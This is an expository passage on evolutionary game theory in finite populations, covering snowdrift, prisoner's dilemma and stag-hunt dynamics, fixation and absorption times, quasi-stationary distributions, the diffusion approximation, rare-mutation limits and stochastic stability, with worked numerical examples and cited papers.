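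Weak selection has a similar effect. In many models, fitness is a fixed baseline plus a small share of the payoff. If fitness in the example game is 90% baseline (set at 1) and 10% payoff, the growth rate drops from 0.17 to 0.024 per individual. The exponential factor is then only 11 for 100 individuals, but still about 2 · 10^10 for 1,000.

### Players who imitate

A different model leads to a similar result for players who copy those who earn more. In *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) set the payoff for mutual cooperation to R = 1 and for mutual defection to P = 0. In each generation, every player plays all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. All players then update at once. Each picks a random neighbour and copies its move only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

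On the complete graph, where everyone plays everyone, the two moves earn the same when the number of cooperators is

δ* = (nS − 1)/(S + T − 1).

Cooper and colleagues prove that, for S above 0, T at least 1 and any fixed ε above 0, the population gets within n^(1/2 + ε) players of δ* in O(log n) generations. If δ* is a whole number, the population soon hits it exactly. Everyone then earns the same, so nobody has a reason to switch and the mixture is permanent. If δ* is not a whole number, the population eventually reaches all-cooperate or all-defect.

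For example, if S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, then δ* = (n − 2)/2. A population of 100 players therefore settles permanently at 49 cooperators. With 101 players, δ* is 49.5, which is not a whole number, so the population must eventually leave the mixture.

The theorem gives the time to leave the mixture as n^(O(n)). This is an upper bound, because it comes from the chance that enough players switch in a single generation to end the game at once. The abstract describes the time as exponential, and an exponential lower bound follows from the same formulas. Below δ* only defectors switch, and above it only cooperators do, so the population can move further from δ* only by overshooting it. On average, the number of players who switch is at most about a quarter of the current distance to δ*. To leave a zone that extends a small fraction of n on both sides of δ* in one generation, at least four times the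 average number of players must switch, even from the edge of the zone. Since players decide independently, the chance of this is exponentially small in n, so the population stays in the zone for exponentially many generations.

Mixtures can also be permanent when selection is deterministic. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, changed the Moran process so that less fit individuals are also more likely to die. In the limit of very strong selection, every step then goes towards the mixture, and the population ends up alternating forever between the two states on either side of it. The exponentially long absorption times in the Moran process thus depend on the less fit type having some chance to increase in number.

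### The mixture disappears on a ring

On a ring, imitation quickly leads to everyone cooperating or everyone defecting in all four games that Cooper and colleagues studied: the snowdrift game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the harmony game, in which cooperating is always better. If each player starts as a cooperator independently with the same fixed probability, this takes O(n) generations with high probability, and O(log n) for some payoffs.

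This follows from the payoffs at the border between a long run of cooperators and a long run of defectors. The last cooperator and the first defector each have one neighbour of each kind, so the cooperator earns 1 + S and the defector earns T. If T is below 1 + S, the defector may copy the cooperator but the cooperator never copies the defector, so the border can move only into the defectors' run. These payoffs don't depend on how many cooperators there are elsewhere. On the complete graph, by contrast, cooperators lose their advantage as they become more common, which holds the population at the mixture.

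For the snowdrift game, all-cooperate therefore wins if T is below S + 1, and all-defect wins if T is above S + 1. Cooperation takes over the ring if getting home is worth more than 1.5 times the effort of clearing the snow. With an effort of 0.5 and a benefit of 1, all players on a ring end up cooperating, while the share of cooperators on the complete graph stays near two thirds.

There are two exceptions. If T = S + 1, the two players at a border earn the same and neither copies the other, so runs of two or more cooperators and runs of two or more defectors persist forever. If T = (S + 1)/2, a lone defector between two runs of cooperators earns as much as its neighbours, so it remains. The second case lies outside the snowdrift game, where T is above 1.

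The guarantee applies to large rings. In simulations on a ring of 100 players with 10% cooperators at the start, Cooper and colleagues found that for some payoffs with T below S + 1, about 40% of runs ended with everyone defecting. For part of this range, cooperation is sure to spread only from four neighbouring cooperators, and the expected number of such groups at the start was 0.01. When 25% of players started as cooperators, over 98% of runs ended in cooperation. On the complete graph with 100 players, the snowdrift game had not ended after 10,000 generations, and the share of cooperators was close to the predicted share.

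The process can also end quickly on the ring under a different update rule. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) examines games in which each type does better against the other. Under one of its rules, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. For a range of payoffs, a single newcomer's type has a fair chance of taking over, and the average time until one type is left is a cubic polynomial in N.

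Other networks are harder to analyse. Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, simulated the snowdrift game and two others on square grids and on networks in which a few players have very many neighbours. Their players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less. On the square grid, the time to a pure state in the snowdrift game rises so steeply with the cost of cooperation that they suspect a sharp transition in the limit of large networks. They show this steep rise for a grid of only 25 players, presumably because larger grids take too long to simulate.

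Cheng and colleagues also criticise the common practice of running a simulation for 10,000 generations, averaging the share of cooperators over the next 1,000 and reporting that average as the stable level. No such level is stable in a finite population whose only absorbing states are all cooperators or all defectors. Cooper and colleagues make the same objection to earlier experiments. The objection is correct, but for a population of realistic size it is more useful to know a level that lasts 10^74 steps.

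### The population before absorption

The long-lived level can be defined exactly as a quasi-stationary distribution, which assigns a probability to each non-absorbing state. If the chain starts with these probabilities, its state still has the same probabilities after any number of steps, provided it has not been absorbed. Méléard and Villemonais (2011) survey the theory in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*. Biologists use it to study populations that are certain to die out but may survive for a very long time first.

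The game with four individuals and payoffs 1 and 2 shows how this works. Its non-absorbing states are one, two or three As. From one A, the chance of moving to two is 1/4 and the chance of absorption is 1/6. From two, the chance of moving to either side is 1/4, and three As mirror one A. Suppose the population has one, two or three As with probabilities 0.307, 0.386 and 0.307. After one step, the probabilities are

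- one A: 0.307 · 7/12 + 0.386 · 1/4 = 0.276
- two As: 0.307 · 1/4 + 0.386 · 1/2 + 0.307 · 1/4 = 0.347
- three As: 0.276, by symmetry.

All three have shrunk by the same factor, about 0.898. The missing probability, 0.102, has gone to the two absorbing states. Dividing by 0.898 gives back the original distribution, so every later step also absorbs 10.2% of what remains. The average time to absorption is 1/0.102, or about 9.8 steps.

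The distribution is a left eigenvector of Q, the matrix of transition probabilities among the non-absorbing states, and its eigenvalue, ρ = 0.898, is the largest eigenvalue of Q. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) states that a finite chain in which every non-absorbing state can reach every other has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and that a chain starting from it survives n steps with probability ρ^n. The escape rate, meaning the chance of absorption per step, is therefore 1 − ρ, and the absorption time is exponentially long exactly when ρ is exponentially close to 1.

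The survival probability is a power of ρ because, however long the chain has already lasted, its future has the same distribution as at the start. The walk against the drift has nearly exponential escape times for the same reason.

A real population does not start from the quasi-stationary distribution, but it may reach it long before absorption. Méléard and Villemonais stress that the distribution is informative only if this happens. Otherwise, populations that last long enough to settle are too rare to matter. In the game with payoffs 1 and 2, a displacement from the even split shrinks by a factor of e in about 3N steps. For 100 individuals, that is about 300 steps, while absorption takes 1.7 billion. Once the population settles, the number of As stays around 50 until absorption, with a standard deviation of about 9.

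The starting point still matters if one type is very rare. In a population of 100, a type that starts with a single individual dies out in about half of all runs, after 70 steps on average. In the other half, it reaches the mixture and stays for over a billion steps. The mean over all runs, about 0.8 billion steps, describes neither group well.

### Estimates with their prefactors

Antal and Scheuring's table gives the growth of the fixation time but leaves out constant factors. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, calculated these factors by way of the quasi-stationary distribution. Write π(k) for its value at k As. The population can be absorbed only from k = 1 or k = N − 1, so the escape rate is

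π(1) × (chance of losing the last A) + π(N − 1) × (chance of losing the last B),

and the average time τ spent in the mixture is 1 divided by this. For the four individuals above, the formula gives 0.307 · 1/6 + 0.307 · 1/6 = 0.102, as it should.

For large N, the hard part is finding π(1) and π(N − 1), which are exponentially small. Assaf and Mobilia use the WKB (Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin) method from quantum mechanics, which assumes that π has the form e^(−N·S(x) − S₁(x)), where x = k/N and both functions are smooth. Substituting this form into the equations for π and sorting the terms by powers of N gives S at leading order and the correction S₁ at the next. As before, S is the integral of the logarithm of the ratio of the downward chance to the upward one.

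This form breaks down near the ends, where the chances of moving up or down fall to zero. There, Assaf and Mobilia replace these chances by straight lines, solve the equations directly, and match the result to the first solution where both are valid. For the game with payoffs 1 and 2, their formulas reduce to

τ ≈ √(12πN) · (32/27)^N.

This is about 1.5 billion steps for 100 individuals, while Antal and Scheuring's exact formula gives 1.7 billion. Most of the difference arises because Assaf and Mobilia simplify the payoffs by letting individuals also play against themselves. Without that simplification, the prefactor is 9/8 times as large, and the remaining error of about 5% shrinks as N grows.

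They also give a separate time for each type, 1 divided by the rate of escape to that end alone. This is the average wait if the other exit were closed, so the two times can differ enormously even though both types have the same fixation time. If escape to all-A is a thousand times rarer than escape to all-B, its separate time is a thousand times as long. But with both exits open, the few runs that end in all-A last no longer on average than the others.

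The method assumes that the population settles at the mixture before fixation, so it does not apply to very weak selection. Its main advantage over the exact sums is that it can be extended to chains that jump more than one state at a time, and perhaps to games with more than two moves.

### Where the diffusion approximation fails

A more common shortcut treats the number of As as a continuous quantity that drifts and diffuses like a particle in a moving liquid. This diffusion (or Fokker–Planck) approximation keeps only the average and variance of each step. The resulting equations are easy to solve, and one would expect the approximation to improve as the population grows.

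Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, show that the diffusion approximation is less accurate for extinction times. Let r be the chance of a step towards the mixture divided by the chance of a step away from it. Each further step away from the mixture adds ln r to the exponent of the true escape time, but adds 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) in the diffusion approximation, which is twice the drift divided by the variance.

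| r | True cost, ln r | Diffusion approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0953 | 0.0952 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

The approximate term for each state never exceeds 2, however strong the drift. It is always too low, so the approximation underestimates how hard it is to escape. These errors add up over a number of states proportional to N, and their sum appears in an exponent.

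For the game with payoffs 1 and 2, r is at most 2 and the approximation gives a growth rate of 0.1667, close to the true rate of 0.1699. The resulting exponential factor is too small by a factor of 1.4 for 100 individuals, 25 for 1,000, and about 10^14 for 10,000. Doering and colleagues tested the approximation on an epidemic model, in which the drift can be stronger. For a population of 1,000, they report that it gives an extinction time about ten million times too short.

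The approximation is reliable only where the drift is weak from the mixture to absorption. Doering and colleagues find that the ratio r must differ from 1 by less than about N^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 individuals. Assaf and Mobilia find the same limit for the strength of selection when they calculate the chance that one type takes over in games like the stag hunt. Many authors also replace the drift with a straight line through the mixture, which lowers the limit to N^(−1/2), or about 0.03.

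Adjusting the drift and the diffusion can correct the exponent, but Doering and colleagues show that the adjusted equation cannot give both the right quasi-stationary distribution and the right escape time. They expect the unadjusted approximation to work well for ordinary fluctuations around the mixture.

Some earlier studies found good agreement between diffusion formulas and simulations. Doering and colleagues attribute one such case to its parameters, which were all in the range of weak drift. Assaf and Mobilia attribute others to the choice of rule. Under the Fermi rule, a popular model of imitation, ln r plotted against the number of As is exactly a straight line, so the straight-line version of the approximation is correct.

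### The distribution of absorption times

The eigenvalues of Q determine the whole distribution of fixation times as well as the escape rate. Ashcroft and colleagues show this for chains that move one step at a time by extending a theorem by Karlin and McGregor. In continuous time, the time a single newcomer's type needs to take over has the same distribution as the sum of N − 1 independent exponential waits. Their rates are the escape rate and its counterparts for the other eigenvalues. For four individuals and payoffs 1 and 2, the three waits average 9.77, 2.40 and 1.23 steps. These averages add up to 13.4 steps, the same as Antal and Scheuring's fixation time.

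The fixation time in a snowdrift game has an almost exponential distribution because one of these waits makes up nearly the whole sum. This happens because, as N grows, one eigenvalue approaches 1 exponentially fast and the others do not. The waits do not correspond to individual states of the population.

The absorption time has a different distribution if no single wait dominates. In *Asymptotic absorption-time distributions in extinction-prone Markov processes*, Hathcock and Strogatz (2022) derived the possible distributions for chains that drift towards the absorbing state. If the chain moves at a roughly even pace, the absorption time follows a normal distribution, because it is the sum of many small waits of similar size. They found this in simulations of an evolutionary game on a ring, where only the borders between the types can move.

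If the rate of conversion is proportional to the number of individuals still to convert, the last few conversions take up a large share of the time. Similarly, someone collecting a set of coupons that arrive at random waits longest for the last ones. The total time then follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. When everyone can meet everyone and one type is always fitter, the takeover is slow at both the start and the end, and the total time is distributed like the sum of two Gumbel-distributed times.

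Hathcock and Strogatz also simulated this game and three other models, with 50 individuals and a million runs each, using parameters that make the chain drift towards an interior state. Absorption times were exponentially distributed in all four models.

The shape determines how well the mean predicts a single run:

| Behaviour of the chain | Distribution of the time | Standard deviation divided by the mean |
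|---|---|---|
| Drifts to the end at an even pace | normal | shrinks like 1/√N |
| Drifts to the end but slows down near it | Gumbel | shrinks like 1/ln N |
| Drifts to a mixture in the interior | exponential | stays near 1 |

In a snowdrift game, a larger population therefore makes the mixture last longer, but does not make its lifetime more predictable. With 100 individuals and payoffs 1 and 2, one run in ten leaves the mixture within about 180 million steps, and one in ten stays in it for more than 4 billion.

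## Cooperators invading a population of defectors

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can take exponentially long to take over a population of defectors. After a lone cooperator appears, cooperation either disappears or takes over within about N ln N steps, where N is the number of players. It nearly always disappears, so the delay comes from the number of attempts needed. In the snowdrift game, a mixture of cooperators and defectors lasts exponentially long because each run is slow.

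If players only copied one another, cooperation could not return after a lone cooperator's type died out. New cooperators arise through mutation, when a copy turns out to be of the other type. Let the mutation rate u be the probability that this happens to a given copy, and let the fixation probability ρ be the chance that a single newcomer's type takes over the whole population. The Moran process makes one copy per step, so in a population of defectors each step has probability uρ of producing a cooperator whose type takes over. The expected wait for such a cooperator is therefore 1/(uρ) steps, or 1/(u · Nρ) generations of N steps each. For a neutral type, which is always as fit as the rest, Nρ = 1 and the expected wait is 1/u generations. This calculation assumes that mutations are rare enough for each mutant's type to take over or die out before the next mutation occurs.

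### The fixation probability

Call cooperators type A and defectors type B, and let π(k) be the chance that A takes over when there are k As. Looking one step ahead, π(k) is the average of π over the possible next states. The chance of losing an A equals the chance of gaining one times the ratio of B's fitness to A's, so

π(k + 1) − π(k) = (ratio at k) × [π(k) − π(k − 1)].

Having one A instead of none adds ρ to the chance of success. Each further A adds as much as the one before it, times the ratio. The A that brings the number from k to k + 1 therefore adds ρ · q(k), where q(k) is the same product of ratios as in the snowdrift game. With N As, success is certain, so all these additions sum to 1 and

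ρ = 1 / [q(0) + q(1) + … + q(N − 1)].

Suppose four players play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and fitness equals payoff. The ratios of defector to cooperator fitness with one, two and three cooperators are 8/3, 2 and 12/7. The products q(0) to q(3) are then 1, 2.67, 5.33 and 9.14, which sum to 18.1. A single cooperator therefore takes over about one time in 18, compared with one in four for a neutral type.

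Antal and Scheuring's integral for large N applies to this game, although they do not work out this case. At a fraction x of cooperators, the ratio is (2 + 2x)/(1 + 2x), which falls from 2 to 4/3 as x rises from 0 to 1. The integral of its logarithm over this range is 0.43, so the fixation probability falls like e^(−0.43N), or 1.54^(−N).

For 50 players, the exponential alone is about 4 · 10^−10. Summing the exact products gives a fixation probability of 7 · 10^−11, compared with 1/50 for a neutral type. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (Souza, Ferreira and Neves, 2018) explains this kind of gap between the exponential and the exact value. Replacing the sum of logarithms by an integral leaves an error that does not disappear as N grows, and this error changes the result by a constant factor but not the exponent. In this game, the exact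 probability settles at about 0.16 times the exponential.

A failed invasion among 50 players lasts about 70 steps on average, and Antal and Scheuring's leading-order formula gives about 1,000 steps for a successful one. But with one mutation per million copies, the expected wait for a successful invasion is about 3 · 10^14 generations. Even if half of the 50 players cooperate at the start, cooperation takes over in only about one in 10,000 runs. A single defector among 49 cooperators takes over about one time in four.

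### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

Cooperators do better if the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, ten rounds against each opponent give these totals:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
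| Always-defect | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat earns one point less than defection when it is rare, but gains a lot once its players meet each other often enough. In a large population, the two strategies earn the same when 1/17 of the players use tit-for-tat. The drift favours defection below this barrier and tit-for-tat above it. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) used this game to show that selection can favour the spread of tit-for-tat from a single player, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*.

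Antal and Scheuring's formula again gives an exponentially small fixation probability, but the integral runs only up to the barrier. The ratio falls from 10/9 at the start to 1 at the barrier, and the integral of its logarithm is about 0.003. This is about 140 times smaller than in the one-shot game, because the cooperators' disadvantage is slight and covers only a short range. The following figures use the exact sum for 100 players and its large-N approximation for the other population sizes, with fitness equal to payoff and one mutation per million copies.

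| Players | Exponential factor, e^(0.003N) | Fixation probability relative to a neutral type | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 240,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.74 | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 10^13 | 4 · 10^−12 | 3 · 10^17 |

With 100 players, a single tit-for-tat player takes over about one time in 24. The products q(k) peak at 1.46 near the barrier, then fall quickly to 0.37 at 20 tit-for-tat players and 0.03 at 30. Their sum is 24, compared with 100 for a neutral type, whose products all equal 1. With 1,000 players, the products reach about 20 at the barrier but become tiny soon after it, so their sum is only a third larger than for a neutral type. Selection favours a single tit-for-tat player in populations of up to roughly 880.

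Knowing that the fixation probability is exponentially small is therefore of little use without knowing the exponent. For tit-for-tat, this fact is irrelevant in a population of 100, but in a population of 10,000 it means that invasion practically never happens. In the one-shot game, 50 players are enough to rule out cooperation.

Nowak and colleagues point out that being at a disadvantage when rare does not by itself limit a type's chance of taking over a population of fixed size, however large. Suppose A earns b against B, while B earns d against its own type and nothing against A. If A's payoff against its own type grows without limit, two As are eventually enough to give A the advantage. Starting from a single A, the probability that A takes over is then close to b/(b + d). With b = 9 and d = 10, that is 47%, even though a lone A is less fit than the Bs.

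### The one-third law

To describe weak selection, let fitness be 1 − w plus w times the payoff, with a very small intensity of selection, w. The ratio at k is about 1 + w · D(k), where D(k) is B's payoff minus A's. The product q(k) is then approximately 1 + w · [D(1) + … + D(k)]. Adding up all the products counts D(1) N − 1 times, D(2) N − 2 times and D(N − 1) once, so

1/ρ ≈ N + w · [(N − 1)D(1) + (N − 2)D(2) + … + D(N − 1)].

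Selection favours A's takeover (ρ > 1/N) if the sum in brackets is negative. D(k) is linear in k, so its weighted average equals its value at the weighted average of k. The weights fall steadily from N − 1 to 1 because the ratio for each state also enters all the later products. The weighted average of k is therefore one third of the way along its range. If each type does better when common, the sum is negative exactly when A already does better than the other type at one third of the population, so the barrier must lie below 1/3.

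For large populations and weak selection, this is the one-third law of Nowak and colleagues. The condition is a + 2b > c + 2d, where a and b are A's payoffs against A and B, and c and d are B's. With the tit-for-tat payoffs above, it requires more than three rounds. Small populations need more rounds, because helping a competitor harms a player more when there are few others. With four players the game must last more than 6.75 rounds on average, and with three players more than 10.5.

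The law also affects whether defection counts as stable. In an infinite population, always-defect is evolutionarily stable in the ten-round game because a few tit-for-tat players earn less than the defectors. For a finite population, Nowak and colleagues also require a newcomer's fixation probability to be below 1/N, and always-defect fails this condition with 100 players.

The law does not hold for every way of updating strategies. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) compares how different models respond to small payoff differences and identifies some in which the law fails.

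Weak selection removes the exponential barrier because the logarithm of each fitness ratio is proportional to w. The exponent is then proportional to wN, so the exponential factor is close to 1 when wN is small. In the ten-round game with 10,000 players and w = 0.001, this factor is only about 1.3, instead of 10^13 with w = 1. Tit-for-tat's fixation probability is then about five times that of a neutral type, compared with 4 · 10^−12 times with w = 1.

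For any fixed w, however small, the exponential dependence on N returns once N is large enough. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (Sample and Allen, 2016) shows that the one-third law depends on letting w go to 0 before N goes to infinity. If N goes to infinity first, selection can favour a newcomer's type over a neutral one only if the newcomer does at least as well against the residents as they do against each other. Tit-for-tat fails this test however many rounds are played, because it earns 9 against defectors, who earn 10 among themselves.

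Whichever order the limits are taken in, A has a higher fixation probability than B if a + b > c + d, meaning that A does better in an evenly split population. In the ten-round game, a + b = 39 and c + d = 24, so tit-for-tat is more likely to replace defection than defection is to replace tit-for-tat, even where both are very unlikely.

### A chain of pure populations

If mutations are rare, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) therefore replaces the full chain with a smaller one whose only states are these pure populations. The smaller chain moves from all-i to all-j with a probability equal to the rate at which j mutants appear times the chance that a single j player takes over a population of i players. The paper proves that, as the mutation rate tends to 0, the share of time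 the full chain spends in each pure population tends to the share the smaller chain spends there. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof and extends the theorem to more general processes.

This greatly reduces the number of states. In an example from *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015), two populations of 20 players with four strategies each have about 3 million joint states, of which only 16 are pure. The method remains common, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) cites a dozen studies of repeated games that use it.

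With two types and equal mutation rates, A's long-run share of the time is ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B), where ρ_A and ρ_B are the fixation probabilities of single A and B newcomers. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 50 players, cooperation's share is about 3 · 10^−10. In the ten-round game with 100 players, tit-for-tat's share is nearly 1, because a single defector is over 10^18 times less likely to take over a tit-for-tat population than a single tit-for-tat player is to take over a population of defectors.

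The small chain's long-run shares do not show how long the population takes to reach them, which can be longer than any real population will last. With 10,000 players in the ten-round game, the share of tit-for-tat is even closer to 1, because its lead in fixation probability also grows exponentially. But a population that starts with defection would still defect for about 10^17 generations.

Unequal mutation rates can change the share of time the population spends at each strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof consider a game with three strategies, each of which does best against its own kind. With ten players and equal rates, the population spends 72% of its time at strategy 1, 6% at strategy 2 and 22% at strategy 3. If players of strategy 2 mutate only a hundredth as often, its share rises to 87%. With 50 players, the same change raises strategy 2's share only to 0.4%, and strategy 3's share stays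 above 91%, because the differences in fixation probability are then much larger than a factor of 100.

The method requires a single mutant to have some chance of taking over. It does not cover models in which a takeover requires several players to make a mistake at the same time.

### Four strategies and the way out of defection

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, used the small chain to compare always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Each pair of players meets for infinitely many rounds, and players sometimes make errors. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Because the partners stay together, two win-stay lose-shift players soon recover from an error, whereas two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating.

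With 10,000 players, a cost of 1 and a constant background fitness of 10 added to the payoffs, the long-run shares are:

| Benefit | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05% | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.1% | 92.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 3.4% | 0.06% | 96.5% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the limit of large populations, always-defect wins if b/c is below 2, and win-stay lose-shift wins if b/c is above 2. Tit-for-tat never wins, but without it the threshold would rise to 3 for weak selection and about 3.6 for strong selection.

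Both thresholds follow from the payoffs. Against a defector, a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates every other round, so it loses c/2 per round on average and the defector gains b/2. Two win-stay lose-shift players earn b − c each, and two defectors earn 0. If b/c is above 2, b − c exceeds b/2, so defectors cannot easily invade win-stay lose-shift. But win-stay lose-shift must also overcome a barrier to replace defection, and under weak selection this barrier is lower than the one defectors face in replacing win-stay lose-shift only if b/c is above 3.

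A population can get from defection to win-stay lose-shift without crossing the high barrier between them if tit-for-tat takes over first. Except for the effects of errors, tit-for-tat earns as much against defectors as they earn against each other, so the barrier to its invasion is very low. Once it has taken over, win-stay lose-shift does as well against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does against itself, and better against other win-stay lose-shift players.

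Adding a third strategy can also return a population to defection. When the only strategies are always-defect and tit-for-tat, the long-run share of tit-for-tat tends to 1 as the population size N grows. If always-cooperate is added, the share of always-defect tends to 1 instead. The probability that always-cooperate replaces error-prone tit-for-tat stays above a fixed positive value as N grows, and so does the probability that always-defect then replaces always-cooperate. But Imhof and colleagues show that the probability of leaving defection is exponentially small in N.

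These results also depend on which strategies the model includes. When Imhof and colleagues added a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, its share was 63% with a benefit of 1.5 and 67% with a benefit of 2. With a benefit of 2.5, its share was only 2%, and win-stay lose-shift again had nearly all the rest.

### How rare mutations have to be

In the small chain, each attempt finishes before the next mutant appears. In the prisoner's dilemma and in games where each type does better when common, attempts end within about N ln N steps, so a mutation rate well below 1/(N ln N) should be low enough for the small chain to be a good approximation. *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) proves this for two-strategy games and a wide class of imitation rules. It measures the error by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences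 between the exact and approximate probabilities of all states.

For 100 players, 1/(N ln N) is about one in 460, but guaranteeing a small error requires a much lower mutation rate. For neutral types, their bound on the error is 8N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) times the mutation rate. Keeping this bound below 0.01 with 100 players requires a rate of at most about 2.4 per million. The bound is not tight, so a somewhat higher rate may also keep the error below 0.01.

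The requirement is much stricter if each type does better when rare, as in the snowdrift game. A successful newcomer then leads to a mixture of the two types, and if another mutation occurs before this mixture ends, the population may never be pure for long. For 100 players and the payoffs 1 and 2 of the earlier example, the mixture lasts 1.7 billion steps on average, so mutations must be much rarer than one per 1.7 billion steps. Wu and colleagues prove that, in such games, the mutation rate must fall at least exponentially with N. If selection weakens in proportion to 1/N, however, a rate of order 1/(N ln N) is enough for every game.

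They expect the same limits to apply with more strategies, as long as no strategies can coexist in a stable mixture. Imhof and colleagues' four strategies do not quite meet this condition. Under their payoffs, a few tit-for-tat players do slightly better than the unconditional cooperators around them, because they retaliate against errors, while a few unconditional cooperators do much better than the tit-for-tat players around them. With 1% errors, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the two strategies would balance at about 1% tit-for-tat. But the exponent for leaving this mixture is only about 4 · 10^−6 per player, so for 10,000 players the exponential factor is about 1.04, again too small to matter.

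### Fixation times and mixing times

With mutation there are no absorbing states, so the time to absorption no longer describes how quickly the chain settles. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, used the mixing time instead. This is the time until the probabilities of all states are within a chosen total variation distance of their long-run values. They found that stronger selection affects mixing times and fixation times in opposite ways:

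| Game | Fixation time without mutation | Mixing time with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Each type does better when common | shorter | longer |
| Each type does better when rare | longer | shorter |

The examples have 100 players, a mutation rate of 1/101 and payoffs of 1 and 2. In the coordination game, both types earn 2 against their own type and 1 against the other. The population quickly settles near the closer pure state, and does so faster under stronger selection. But the long-run distribution is split equally between the two sides, and to switch sides the population must cross the middle against the drift. If the population starts on one side, the chance that it is there after t steps is about ½(1 + e^(−Et)), where E is the rate at which the difference between the probabilities of the two sides decays. The distance from the long-run distribution is then ½e^(−Et), which takes ln 2/E steps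 to fall to 1/4.

For rare mutations, the small chain gives E = 2uρ, because each strategy, once fixed, is replaced at rate uρ. Stronger selection makes a takeover quicker but lowers its probability ρ, and the mixing time depends on ρ. If fitness equals payoff, ρ falls like (27/32)^N, up to a factor that changes much more slowly. This is the reciprocal of the (32/27)^N by which the fixation time grows in the corresponding game where the rarer type does better. Swapping the payoffs inverts every fitness ratio, so the minimum in the products of these ratios, which traps a population at the mixture in that game, becomes a maximum that a newcomer has to get past.

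Black and colleagues' mutation rate of 1/101 is too high for this formula, because new mutants appear before earlier invasion attempts have ended. They instead calculated E with the WKB method and found that the mixing time still grows exponentially with N. In the game where the rarer type does better, the long-run distribution is centred on the mixture, so the population only has to move there, and stronger selection speeds this up.

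## Coordination with occasional mistakes: the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, cooperating gives a higher payoff when enough others cooperate, and defecting does otherwise. Economists usually study such coordination games with players who choose the best reply, the move with the higher payoff against what the others last did, rather than copying or reproducing. With a small probability ε, each player makes the other move by mistake. Any number of players can err at once, so the chain can get from any state to any other and no state is absorbing. The quantity of interest is therefore the time a population of defectors takes to first reach cooperation. A lone cooperator changes nobody's best reply, so several players have to err together, whereas in the Moran process a single mutant's type could take over by luck.

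### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

Take the stag hunt with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and set T = 1.5. If a fraction x of the others cooperate, cooperating earns 3x on average and defecting earns 1 + 0.5x. The two are equal at x = 0.4, so cooperation is the best reply once 40% cooperate. In general the threshold is

x* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

All-cooperate is payoff dominant in every stag hunt, because everyone gets R there, which is more than the P they get in all-defect. A move is risk dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperation is risk dominant when R + S > T + P, or equivalently when the threshold is below 1/2. With T = 1.5, cooperation is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. If T rises to 2.5, R is still three times P, but the threshold rises to 2/3 and defection becomes risk dominant.

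When players make best replies and errors are rare and equally likely everywhere, a large population spends nearly all its time in the long run at the risk-dominant state. That state is cooperation if the threshold for cooperation is below 1/2, and defection if it is above 1/2, even though everyone earns less under defection.

### Counting errors

Kandori, Mailath and Rob derived this result in 1993 for players who all meet one another. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) presents a version of their model in which each player has some chance of revising its move in each period. Without errors, the population always ends in all-cooperate or all-defect. With 101 players and a threshold of 40%, each player has 100 opponents, so it takes 40 errors for cooperation to take over from all-defect and 60 for defection to take over from all-cooperate.

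For small ε, the chance of leaving all-defect in a given period is therefore of order ε^40, and the chance of leaving all-cooperate is of order ε^60. In the long run the population switches equally often in each direction, so the ratio of time spent defecting to time spent cooperating is of order ε^20, which tends to 0 as ε does. States that keep a positive share of the time in this limit are called stochastically stable, and all-cooperate is the only one here.

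Each player responds to the fraction of cooperators in the whole population. One error changes that fraction by only 1/N, so reaching the threshold takes 0.4N errors. These errors must also happen at nearly the same time, because players who cooperate by mistake go back to defecting at their next revision.

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) proves a theorem for finding the stochastically stable states even when there are more than two candidates. The method is to draw, for each candidate, arrows that lead to it from all the others, directly or through one another, and to add up the errors that the arrows require. The candidates with the lowest possible total are stochastically stable. In Young's own model, players know only a sample of r past plays. A run of about 0.4r errors can then be enough to start the change, so the change is slow when the sample is large, but a large population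 does not slow it.

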